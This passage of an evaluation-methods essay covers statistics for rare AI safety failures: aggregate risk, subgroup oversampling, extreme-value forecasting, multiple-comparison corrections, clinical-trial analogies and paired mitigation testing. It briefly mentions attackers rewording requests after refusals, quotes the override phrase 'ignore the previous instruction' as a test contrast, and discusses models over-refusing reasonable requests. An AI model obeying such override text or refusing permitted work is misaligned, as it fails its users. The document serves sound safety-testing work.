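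If each use of a model fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 1,000 uses, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. When each prompt has its own failure rate, the chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aggregate risk.

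Both formulas assume that uses are independent once the failure rates are known. A tester who plugs in a single average rate also assumes that each use draws a new prompt at random from the same mix. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. If 100 people each send a different random prompt, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If one person sends the same random prompt 100 times, the chance is 1%, because every attempt has the same result.

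The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewords the request is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first. Within a conversation, one bad response can make the next more likely, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input.

The expected number of failures is easier to defend because it equals n times the average failure rate whether or not the uses are independent. A service with a million uses a day and an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would average about 100 failures a day, although dependence between uses could make them cluster.

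### Oversampling a rare subgroup

Random sampling is an inefficient way to study a rare subgroup. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. At that rate, a tester would need about 60 million random messages to collect 30,000 that show these signs.

Oversampling means deliberately including more cases from a subgroup than its share of real use would produce. The tester then estimates the overall failure rate by weighting each subgroup's observed rate f̂ₛ by its deployment share dₛ:

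F̂ = Σ dₛ f̂ₛ.

Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.05% of use, and the failure rate is 10% in the subgroup and 1% everywhere else. A random test of 10,000 messages would include about five from the subgroup, and an estimate from five cases would typically be off by 13 percentage points. If the tester takes 2,000 of the 10,000 cases from the subgroup, the typical error falls to 0.7 points. The typical error of the overall estimate rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 points, provided the tester weights each group's failure rate by its share of use. Without the weights, the tester would report an overall failure rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 1.0%.

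Severity can justify even heavier oversampling. By a standard result from survey sampling, a fixed number of tests gives the most precise estimate of expected harm when each subgroup's number of cases is proportional to dₛvₛ√(fₛ(1 − fₛ)), where vₛ is the severity. Self-harm prompts made up 1% of the test in the first section's invented comparison of models A and B, but this rule would give them 89% of the cases if all three subgroups had similar failure rates.

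Reweighting works only if the tester knows each subgroup's share of deployment cases and the test cases in each subgroup resemble real ones. An error in the share changes the overall estimate but not the subgroup's failure rate. Unrepresentative cases are a more serious problem. If the tester picks especially difficult conversations about suicide, as OpenAI did to compare two model versions, reweighting by subgroup can't recover the failure rate in ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling a benchmark result an observed frequency instead of a probability of harm. They also found that safety benchmarks typically report no confidence intervals.

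Testers can apply the same idea to responses. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

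### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

A hierarchical model estimates all the subgroups' failure rates together. It assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, learns that distribution from the data, and pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the overall mean. Small subgroups move the most because their own data are the least informative. In a simple version, the estimate for a subgroup with k failures in n cases is

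(k + mμ)/(n + m),

where μ is the mean rate across subgroups and m is how many cases' worth of evidence the other subgroups supply. If the other subgroups have similar rates, m will be large.

Hierarchical models can reduce the average error considerably. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends them for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points and argues that analysing each group separately tends to exaggerate the differences. In its guidance, NIST recommends a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which it tried on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

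An auditor looking for a rare, severe failure could miss it because the statistical model may treat a real outlier as noise. Suppose the mean failure rate is 2% and the other subgroups are given the weight of 50 cases, which adds one failure. A subgroup with three failures in six cases then gets an estimate of (3 + 1)/(6 + 50), or 7%, which is far too low if its true rate is 50%. The estimate would rise to 28% with 30 failures in 60 cases, and to 46% with 300 in 600.

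The assumption of a common distribution is least plausible for subgroups where the auditor has a specific reason to expect problems. Indirect hints of suicide in Swahili, for example, may have little in common with direct requests in English. An auditor who uses a hierarchical model should therefore publish the raw counts and a separate exact interval for every severe subgroup. Grouping similar subgroups before pooling also helps.

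Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using about 50,000 test patients and 158 subgroups listed in advance. Even with this many patients, only 36.5% of the 156 subgroups for which the calculation was possible were large enough to reliably detect a difference of the chosen size. The share fell from 75% for subgroups defined by one property to 31% for those defined by two and zero for those defined by three.

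Adu Bonsu suggests three options for a high-priority subgroup: collect more data, use a hierarchical estimate in the meantime, or restrict the model's use. If a failure could kill someone, collecting more data or restricting use is safer, because a hierarchical estimate is steadier but does not protect patients.

### Forecasting from small samples

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even if it has not caused one yet.

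1. Estimate the failure probability p of each prompt in a sample of, for example, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as the top 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

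The result is a forecast of the worst prompt among 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes, and the method assumes the shape that produces a straight line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

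If a forecast of one incident a month is off by a factor of ten, the true rate could be one every three days or one every ten months. Underestimates are more serious because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while overestimates mostly waste effort. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a forecast-scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

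Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a rough substitute for the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller test that used complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt's failure rate would exceed 50%.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates of complete harmful answers to forecast the worst rewording in a new set. The forecasts were accurate, but the new set was little more than twice the size of the first. Because they split the rewordings at random, versions of the same request probably appeared in both sets. This was much easier than predicting how a new model would behave in deployment.

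The most important assumption behind extrapolation is that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that distribution changes, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. If the sample contains no long conversations in Swahili, the ten highest scores carry no information about them, so extrapolation can miss this hidden subgroup for the same reason that an average does.

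*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If a tenth of prompts produce a long response, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extremely long one, the last event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. At each step, the program generates new prompts similar to those that reached the previous one. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessive length and repetition, which increase gradually. It would be harder to apply to a failure with no intermediate stages. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate rates in real use.

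To make test cases more realistic, OpenAI has replayed past conversations with a new model to see how it would have responded, a method described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Another account of the work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that for GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. A secondary account, *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), says the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were about tenfold.

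Replayed conversations represent ordinary use much better than most benchmarks if people use the new model in similar ways. But a replay still needs a large sample to catch rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a replay of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

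## False alarms and misses when many subgroups are tested

An audit of dozens of subgroups will usually turn up a few that look bad by chance, even if the system is equally reliable on all of them. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on 40 separate subgroups of 50 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 4% in every one. The chance that any particular subgroup shows six or more failures, an observed rate of at least 12%, is only 1.44%. But the chance that at least one of the 40 does so is

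1 − (1 − 0.0144)⁴⁰ ≈ 44%.

The auditor can reduce false alarms by requiring more failures before flagging a subgroup, but will then miss more real weaknesses. The last column of the table shows how often the auditor would miss a subgroup whose true failure rate is 12%.

| Failures in 50 needed to flag a subgroup | Chance of flagging at least one of the 40 | Chance of missing a subgroup with a true rate of 12% |
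|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 27% |
| 6 | 44% | 44% |
| 7 | 13% | 61% |
| 8 | 3% | 75% |

The first row shows the results of testing each subgroup at the usual 5% level. The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subgroup is tested at 0.125%. The auditor then flags a subgroup only if it has at least eight failures, because the probability of seven or more by chance is 0.36%, while the probability of eight or more is 0.08%. The correction nearly eliminates false alarms, but the auditor misses the weak subgroup three times in four.

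More data would reduce misses. With 150 prompts per subgroup, the Bonferroni threshold is 15 failures, and the auditor would miss the weak subgroup only 19% of the time. Testing more subgroups makes misses more likely. The self-harm schema described earlier has 3,519 possible subgroups. If an auditor tested them all with 50 prompts each, they would need to see 11 failures to flag a subgroup, and they would have a 97% chance of missing one with a true failure rate of 12%.

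### What each correction controls

Some corrections for multiple testing limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of flagging at least one subgroup by mistake, while others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged subgroups that are flagged by mistake. An auditor who flags 20 subgroups with a false discovery rate of 10% should expect about two false alarms. Someone about to publicly name one subgroup as unsafe needs the stricter family-wise guarantee, but someone listing subgroups for further testing can usually accept a few false alarms.

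The four common procedures all start from p-values. Here, a subgroup's p-value is the chance of seeing at least as many failures as it had if its true failure rate were 4%. The auditor sorts the m subgroups from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares each p-value with a limit. In the example, one subgroup has nine failures, one has eight, two have seven, and the other 36 have four or fewer.

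| Procedure | Limit for the p-value at rank i | Error limited to 5% | Subgroups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.05/m | Family-wise | 2 |
| Holm | 0.05/(m − i + 1), stopping at the first p-value above its limit | Family-wise | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.05i/m, flagging everything up to the last p-value within its limit | False discovery | 4 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | As above, but with 0.05 divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m | False discovery | 1 |

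Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer subgroups, so simplicity is almost the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's. The gain is small when few subgroups are flagged. After two flags, Holm's limit has risen only from 0.125% to 0.132%.

Benjamini–Hochberg is more sensitive, but its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. Subgroups in a safety test often overlap, since a prompt in Swahili about suicide belongs to at least three of them. Comparing each subgroup with the rest of the test can also create negative relationships, because a high failure rate among men makes women look better. Benjamini–Yekutieli's guarantee holds for any relationship between the tests, which is why Siegl and colleagues made it the default in their subgroup search, but it is much less sensitive. With 40 subgroups it divides the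 5% by about 4.3, and in the example it flags fewer subgroups than Bonferroni.

Whether Benjamini–Hochberg flags one subgroup depends on how the others did, which is awkward for anyone concerned with rare, serious failures. In the example, it flags the two subgroups with seven failures each. If the two worst subgroups had performed normally, it would have flagged neither, even though the evidence about them would be the same. The false discovery rate also counts every flag equally, whether the failure is an insult or encouragement to self-harm. An auditor who uses Benjamini–Hochberg should still report the failure count and interval for each severe subgroup.

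None of these corrections can fix an inaccurate p-value. Adu Bonsu simulated subgroups of 25 patients on which two models were equally accurate. The test signalled a difference 61% of the time, about twice as often as the large-sample formula predicted. With pass/fail results, an auditor can avoid this problem by calculating exact probabilities, as in the chatbot example.

### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

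Suppose an auditor tests 40 subgroups with 50 prompts each, and every subgroup has a true failure rate of 4%. By chance alone, the subgroup with the most failures will have between five and six on average, an observed rate of 11%. If the auditor tests that subgroup again on 50 new prompts, it will average two failures, or 4%.

The same bias affects subgroups that really are weak. Suppose 39 subgroups have a true failure rate of 4% and one has a true rate of 12%. The weak subgroup has more failures than any other only about half the time. When it reaches the Bonferroni threshold of eight failures, its observed rate averages 18%, because the threshold excludes every sample in which it had fewer failures. With a threshold of five, the average is 14%. A stricter correction therefore makes a flag more trustworthy, but it also makes the observed failure rate overstate the true rate by more.

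A fresh sample removes the bias because the chance variation that made a subgroup stand out does not carry over to new cases. An auditor can get one by collecting more cases or by setting part of the data aside before the search. Siegl and colleagues split each dataset into four equal parts, for training the model, finding subgroups, testing their significance and measuring the final results. Splitting a small dataset this way leaves few cases for each step. When fewer than 2,500 cases were available for the search, the significance test discarded almost every subgroup found.

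Bissoto and colleagues made a similar separation in their 2026 study of the model for enlarged hearts. They fitted the clustering algorithm on 22,263 X-rays and then assigned 22,281 others to the resulting 15 subgroups. On this second set, they compared each subgroup with all the remaining images and applied a Bonferroni correction. Sensitivity differed significantly in seven of the 15 subgroups, and accuracy in 11. Among the 17 subgroups defined by recorded facts, sensitivity differed significantly in six and accuracy in eight.

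This is good evidence that the differences between the discovered subgroups are not just luck, but some of the figures may still be biased. The lowest sensitivity, 10% in the subgroup made up largely of heavy men, is the worst of 15 results on the second set, so the true sensitivity is probably somewhat higher. Its confidence interval runs from about zero to 20%, and even the upper end is far below the overall 47%. Both sets also come from the same collection of X-rays, so the result might not hold at another hospital.

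### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

Sometimes an auditor wants to show that no subgroup is very bad. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide a method for this that works even with thousands of overlapping groups. It uses the bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Calculate how far each group's failure rate is from a target, such as the overall rate.
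2. Draw a new dataset of the same size by picking cases at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculate every group's difference.
3. Find the group whose difference moved the most, after scaling for group size, and record how far it moved.
4. Repeat many times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values sets the margin of error for all the groups.

Because the third step always takes the largest movement, the resulting bounds hold for all the groups together with 95% confidence. The auditor can then look for the worst group and quote its bound without further correction. The method also accounts for overlap between groups. Two groups that share most of their cases move together, so including both adds little to the margin, whereas Bonferroni counts both in full.

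In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès tested a prediction method designed to give ranges that contain the right answer 90% of the time. They checked it on 1,275 overlapping intervals of an input running from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time on every interval of length 2.

Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging groups than for certifying them, arguing that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. The same is usually true of safety tests, since a false alarm mostly wastes effort while a false clearance can leave a dangerous weakness in place. They examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. Their method flagged groups whose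 false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%.

The guarantees apply to large samples and are of little use for rare subgroups. In the demonstration, the bounds are calculated differently for any group with less than 1% of the cases, because its rate is too unstable to estimate well. Halving a group widens its margin by about 40% above that size, but quadruples it below. An auditor with a few small, severe subgroups is better off oversampling them and dividing the 5% error allowance among exact bounds. If each of 40 subgroups has no failures in 50 cases, the bound that covers all of them at once is 12.5%, compared with 5.8% for one subgroup alone.

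### What clinical trials learned

Medical researchers have argued about subgroups for decades, because doctors want to know which patients a treatment helps. The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin cut deaths in the first month by 23%. The researchers divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results can be. Peto (2011) gives the counts in *Current misconception 3*.

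| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |
| Total | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini and appeared to halve the death rate for Capricorns. Peto points out that many subgroup results that sound more plausible have no better statistical support.

A common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and conclude that the treatment works in one and not in the other because only one result is significant. In the chatbot example, that would be like concluding that a subgroup with eight failures is worse than one with seven because only the first was flagged. The correct method is a test of interaction, which compares the two effects directly. If the treatment changes the outcome by d₁ in one subgroup and d₂ in the other, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the test statistic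 is

z = (d₁ − d₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

A value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends running such tests and publishing the estimated difference with its confidence interval. It also warns that the tests usually have little power. If a trial splits into two equal halves, the standard error of d₁ − d₂ is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference in effect between the halves therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

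A test of interaction doesn't protect against choosing the subgroups after seeing the results. When the test is used to check whether aspirin worked differently for Libras and Geminis than for the other star signs, a rough calculation from the death counts gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02. But 12 signs make 66 possible pairs, and the researchers picked the pair with the worst results. After a Bonferroni correction for 66 comparisons, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

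The usual protection is prespecification, which means naming the subgroup before the trial, but Peto considers it only a partial remedy. If researchers name a single subgroup, have good reason to expect a difference and predict its direction, the result deserves somewhat more weight than other subgroup results. A protocol that lists several subgroups can still give seriously wrong answers. Similarly, writing a schema before testing stops the auditor from inventing subgroups to fit the results, but testing 40 prespecified subgroups produces as many chance findings as testing any other 40.

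Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist called ICEMAN, described in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020). The checklist has five main questions about a subgroup effect in a trial, each with a close equivalent for an AI audit.

| Question about a trial | Equivalent for an AI audit |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Did the auditor write down in advance that the model would do worse here? |
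| Does earlier evidence support it? | Have other tests, or tests of similar models, found the same weakness? |
| Does a test of interaction make chance an unlikely explanation? | Does a direct comparison with the other cases do so? |
| Did they test only a few factors, or allow for the number? | Did the auditor count every subgroup examined, including unreported ones? |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points? | Did the auditor choose a limit such as "more than ten messages" before seeing results? |

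The p-value counts no more than any other answer on the checklist, so a result with a borderline p-value can be fairly credible if the auditor predicted it and other evidence supports it. The experts who wrote the checklist disagreed about where to set the p-value limits and compromised on 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The earlier criteria in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* also include whether closely related outcomes show the same pattern. For a chatbot, an auditor could check whether the weakness persists with a different grader.

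Few trials meet these standards. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, examined 379 cancer trials that tested 4,148 subgroup effects. If no subgroup had differed and every test had used the 5% level, about 207 would have been significant by chance. Only one trial corrected for the number of tests. The trials' researchers made 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in some group, and Sherry and colleagues rated 94 of them as having low or very low credibility on ICEMAN, a tool for assessing such claims. Trials that missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects than the others, which suggests that some researchers were looking for a positive result to report after the main one failed.

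A subgroup claim with low credibility may still be true, and researchers seldom check. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* examined 117 claims from the abstracts of 64 trials, 46 of which were supported by a test of interaction. Other researchers had tried to confirm only five of those 46 claims, and none of them found a significant difference. Five attempts are too few to estimate how many such claims are wrong, and some may have lacked the power to detect a real difference. But the estimated effects shrank whenever later studies were combined, as expected if there was selection bias.

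Peto advises assuming that a treatment's overall proportional effect applies to every subgroup, and giving little weight to apparent exceptions. This is a poor default for AI systems. Chance produces false alarms in the same way in both fields, but large differences between subgroups are common in AI systems, as the chest-drain and privacy results show. A surprising subgroup result in an AI evaluation is therefore more likely to be real than a surprising result for one star sign in a clinical trial.

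### When the test finds nothing

Treating a subgroup as safe because its result was not significant can do more damage in a safety audit than a false alarm. In the chatbot example, a subgroup with seven failures in 50 does not reach the Bonferroni threshold, but its observed failure rate is 14%, with an exact 95% interval from about 6% to 27%.

*A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of aspirin for preventing strokes in people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood to the brain. The study suggested that aspirin did not help women, but only 179 of its 585 patients were women, too few to support that conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

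In Adu Bonsu's audit of the two intensive-care models, none of the 158 subgroups met the full standard for high priority, either before or after correction for multiple tests. Adu Bonsu explicitly warns against reading this as evidence that there was no important problem. The highest-scoring subgroup, heart patients aged 80 or over, scored 0.31, above the priority threshold of 0.25, but its interval of 0.22 to 0.40 was too wide for a firm conclusion.

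Nine subgroups showed a gap between the models larger than the chosen minimum, but this result was not corrected for the number of tests. Eight of the nine were made up of all the heart patients or subsets of that group. These eight include many of the same people, so they are closer to one finding than to eight. Of the nine, only the full group of 3,386 heart patients had enough data for a reliable result.

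To show that a subgroup is safe, an auditor has to assume it is unsafe until the data show otherwise. The auditor sets the highest acceptable failure rate in advance and clears the subgroup only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below that limit. A small sample then makes clearance harder instead of easier. Schandelmaier and colleagues similarly note that their checklist covers only claims that a difference exists, and that claims of no difference need other criteria.

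The multiple comparisons problem also arises when a developer concludes that many subgroups have acceptable failure rates. If 40 subgroups were all exactly at the highest acceptable rate, a developer using a separate 95% confidence bound for each would wrongly clear up to two of them on average. To claim that every subgroup passed, the developer therefore needs bounds that hold for all subgroups at once with 95% confidence.

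### Whether exploratory findings need to be robust

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran no significance tests on the subgroups in their hip-fracture audit. They accept that readers might doubt findings based on one person's judgement and a handful of cases, but argue that the audit's purpose is to discover where a model might perform unexpectedly badly, not to prove a statistically robust effect.

The abnormal-bone finding is stronger than this defence suggests. If the model's ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 X-rays, the chance of three or more falling on six particular X-rays would be about 1 in 4,600. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for roughly 230 properties as rare as this one. However, the team chose this property after seeing the errors, and nobody knows how many others the radiologist considered.

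The counterargument is that people act on exploratory findings. Sherry and colleagues describe ARTIST, a stomach cancer trial that found no overall benefit from adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy but suggested one for patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Researchers then ran a second trial, ARTIST 2, on those patients and found no difference. A speaker in the panel discussion of the *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* had seen several such disappointments. He called them a potentially huge waste of research and asked for explicit standards for when to run a new trial in a subgroup.

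A retest can make a false alarm look like a real problem that has been fixed. Suppose an AI developer retrains a model to fix the worst of the 40 identical subgroups, where the observed failure rate was 11%. On a new test, the rate will average 4% even if the retraining did nothing. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the subgroup had a special weakness and that the retraining fixed it, and might use the same retraining elsewhere. If the retraining made the model refuse more requests, users would have more reasonable requests refused.

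Both sides are right about different decisions. An auditor needs very little evidence to look at more cases, and a strict test at that point would hide many real weaknesses, as the Bonferroni correction does in the chatbot example. Retraining a model or telling the public about a weakness requires more evidence. ARTIST 2 also looks less wasteful by this standard, because a confirmatory trial on the right patients was the proper way to find out whether to change their treatment, and the real waste would have been to change it without a trial.

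### A two-stage rule

An audit can limit both misses and false alarms by first flagging subgroups with a lenient threshold, then retesting those subgroups on new cases with a strict one. Suppose again that one of the 40 subgroups has a true failure rate of 12% and the rest have 4%.

1. In the search, the auditor tests 50 prompts per subgroup and flags any with five or more failures. This catches the weak subgroup 73% of the time, along with about two false alarms.
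2. In the confirmation, the auditor collects 200 new prompts for each flagged subgroup and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number flagged, not for the original 40. With three flagged, a subgroup needs 15 failures. One with a true rate of 4% reaches that 1.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 12% falls short 1.5% of the time.

Overall, the rule finds the weak subgroup about 72% of the time and uses about 2,500 prompts. If the auditor spread the same number evenly over all 40 subgroups, each would get 63 prompts, and a Bonferroni test would find the weak one only 34% of the time. The chance of confirming any false alarm is below 5% in both designs.

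The new prompts must come from a written definition of the subgroup. If the auditor rewords the prompts that failed in the search, the confirmation will mostly repeat the original result. The confirmation sample must also be large enough for the subgroup, as *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends for follow-up trials. New cases are much easier to get for chatbots than for medical imaging, where a hospital might take years to collect enough X-rays of hips with Paget's disease.

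The weakness of the rule is that a subgroup missed in the search never gets a second look, which happens 27% of the time in this example. That may be acceptable for insults but not for encouragement to self-harm. The thresholds should therefore depend on severity:

- If a failure could contribute to a death, the subgroup goes straight to the large test, whatever the search found. The developer can restrict the system or send such cases to a person in the meantime, and lifts the restriction only when the upper bound on the failure rate is low enough.
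- If a failure could cause serious but recoverable harm, a low threshold in the search makes sense, even at the cost of several false alarms.
- If a failure is a nuisance, the auditor can use a high threshold and limit the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate.

For the most severe subgroups, a single failure may be reason enough to investigate, but only where the acceptable failure rate is very low. At a true rate of 4%, 87% of subgroups would show at least one failure in 50 cases, so a single failure would not be a useful trigger for investigation. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, only 5% of subgroups would show one.

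An auditor who can run only one stage of testing can favour severe subgroups by dividing the 5% unequally, as long as the auditor fixes the division before testing. In the chatbot example, the auditor might give 1.5% to each of the three most severe subgroups and share the remaining 0.5% among the other 37. Each of the three would need six failures instead of eight to be flagged, which reduces the chance of missing a true failure rate of 12% from 75% to 44%. Each of the other 37 would need ten failures, and the auditor would miss the same failure rate 93% of the time.

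Repeating the confirmation test until a subgroup passes would raise the chance of wrongly clearing it. If the subgroup's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, each test has up to a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. A developer who makes five ineffective fixes, and tests each on new cases, has up to a 23% chance of at least one wrongful clearance. The auditor should therefore set the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% among them.

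## Measuring a mitigation subgroup by subgroup

A safety mitigation can lower the average failure rate and still make a model much less safe on a rare subgroup. Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts of every kind. After extra safety training, the failure rate falls to 4% on the common kinds, which make up 95% of the test, and rises to 30% on the other 5%. The new aggregate is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%.

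The developer can truthfully say that failures have nearly halved, although they have tripled in the rare subgroup. That subgroup now accounts for 28% of all failures, up from 5%.

Whether the training did more good than harm depends on how severe the rare failures are. Suppose the test has the same mix of cases as real use, and one failure in the rare subgroup does v times as much harm as a failure elsewhere. Expected harm was then proportional to 9.5 + 0.5v before the training and 3.8 + 1.5v after it, so the training increased expected harm if v is above 5.7. If the rare subgroup is encouragement to self-harm and the common failures are insults, v is probably far above 5.7.

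### Why the effects are uneven

Safety training works most reliably on cases that resemble its examples, and most of those examples are common requests in widely spoken languages. A model that learns to decline particular phrases may also become less careful with others. Even training that has nothing to do with safety can affect some subgroups more than others. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models were trained on harmless data in one language at a time, the effect on their compliance with harmful requests varied with the model and the language. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, compliance fell after training in every language except Chinese.

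The usual problem with a filter is that the developer chooses a single threshold for its overall results. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score. Scores average 0 for harmless requests, 3 for harmful requests in English and 1.5 for harmful requests in Swahili, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer blocks everything above 2, the filter wrongly blocks 2.3% of harmless requests. It catches 84% of the harmful English requests but only 31% of the harmful Swahili requests. If 95% of the harmful test prompts are in English and the rest are in Swahili, the developer will see an overall catch rate of 81%.

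Catching 84% in Swahili would take a threshold of 0.5, which would also block 31% of harmless requests. A separate threshold for Swahili would limit the extra blocking to Swahili speakers, but they would still get poor service. The better remedy is a filter that is more accurate in Swahili.

A filter that only blocks responses cannot make a safe response unsafe, except where silence is harmful, as it may be for a suicidal user. Training can make responses either safer or less safe, so a tester has to count changes in both directions.

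### The same prompts before and after

The tester should give the model the same prompts with and without the mitigation, keeping the grader and all other settings the same. The table continues the example with 4,000 invented results.

| Subgroup | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe both times | Safe both times | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (3,800 prompts) | 260 | 32 | 120 | 3,388 | 10% to 4% |
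| Rare (200 prompts) | 4 | 44 | 16 | 136 | 10% to 30% |
| All (4,000 prompts) | 264 | 76 | 136 | 3,524 | 10% to 5.3% |

The rare subgroup has 5% of the prompts but 44 of the 76 responses that became unsafe. A report that gave only the net improvement of 188 responses would leave those 76 out.

The standard significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the mitigation makes no difference, a change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In the rare subgroup, 44 of 48 changes went from safe to unsafe, which would happen by chance far less than once in a million tests. The size of the effect matters too. If b responses became safe and c became unsafe among n prompts, the change in the failure rate has an approximate 95% interval of

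(c − b)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n.

For the rare subgroup, that is a rise of 20 percentage points, give or take 6.

Pairing is especially useful when a subgroup is small. Suppose failures rise from 5 to 15 among 50 prompts because one unsafe response becomes safe and 11 safe ones become unsafe. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.006. A test that treated the two runs as if they used different prompts would give about 0.02, which might not be significant after correcting for the number of subgroups. Showing that the mitigation works less well in this subgroup than in others also requires a test of interaction.

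Some changes would happen without the mitigation, because responses vary from run to run. If every prompt had a 10% chance of failing on each run, two runs of the unmodified model on 200 prompts would give about 18 changes in each direction. McNemar's test allows for this, but a reader of the table might blame the mitigation for all the newly unsafe responses. The tester can measure the background rate by running the original model twice, or collect several responses to each prompt and compare failure rates.

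### Harmless counterparts

To catch over-refusal, the tester needs a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt, as similar as possible. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) make such pairs from templates in *How I Aligned Your Model*. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks and translates the remaining sentence. It then fills the blanks with either harmful or harmless words, so the two versions share their phrasing.

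Reynolds uses a different kind of contrast, in which the same words have different roles. For example, "ignore the previous instruction" may be a user's command or part of a quotation that the user wants analysed.

Neuwinger and colleagues trained several small open models on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, in 44 languages. They then trained each model to prefer its own better responses, and tested it in up to 60 languages. The table gives their results for three models before and after both stages.

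| Model | Unsafe answers, average over languages | Worst language afterwards | Over-refusal in English | Over-refusal, average over languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% to 1.4% | Zulu, 9.7% | 20.8% to 6.2% | 10.3% to 6.3% |
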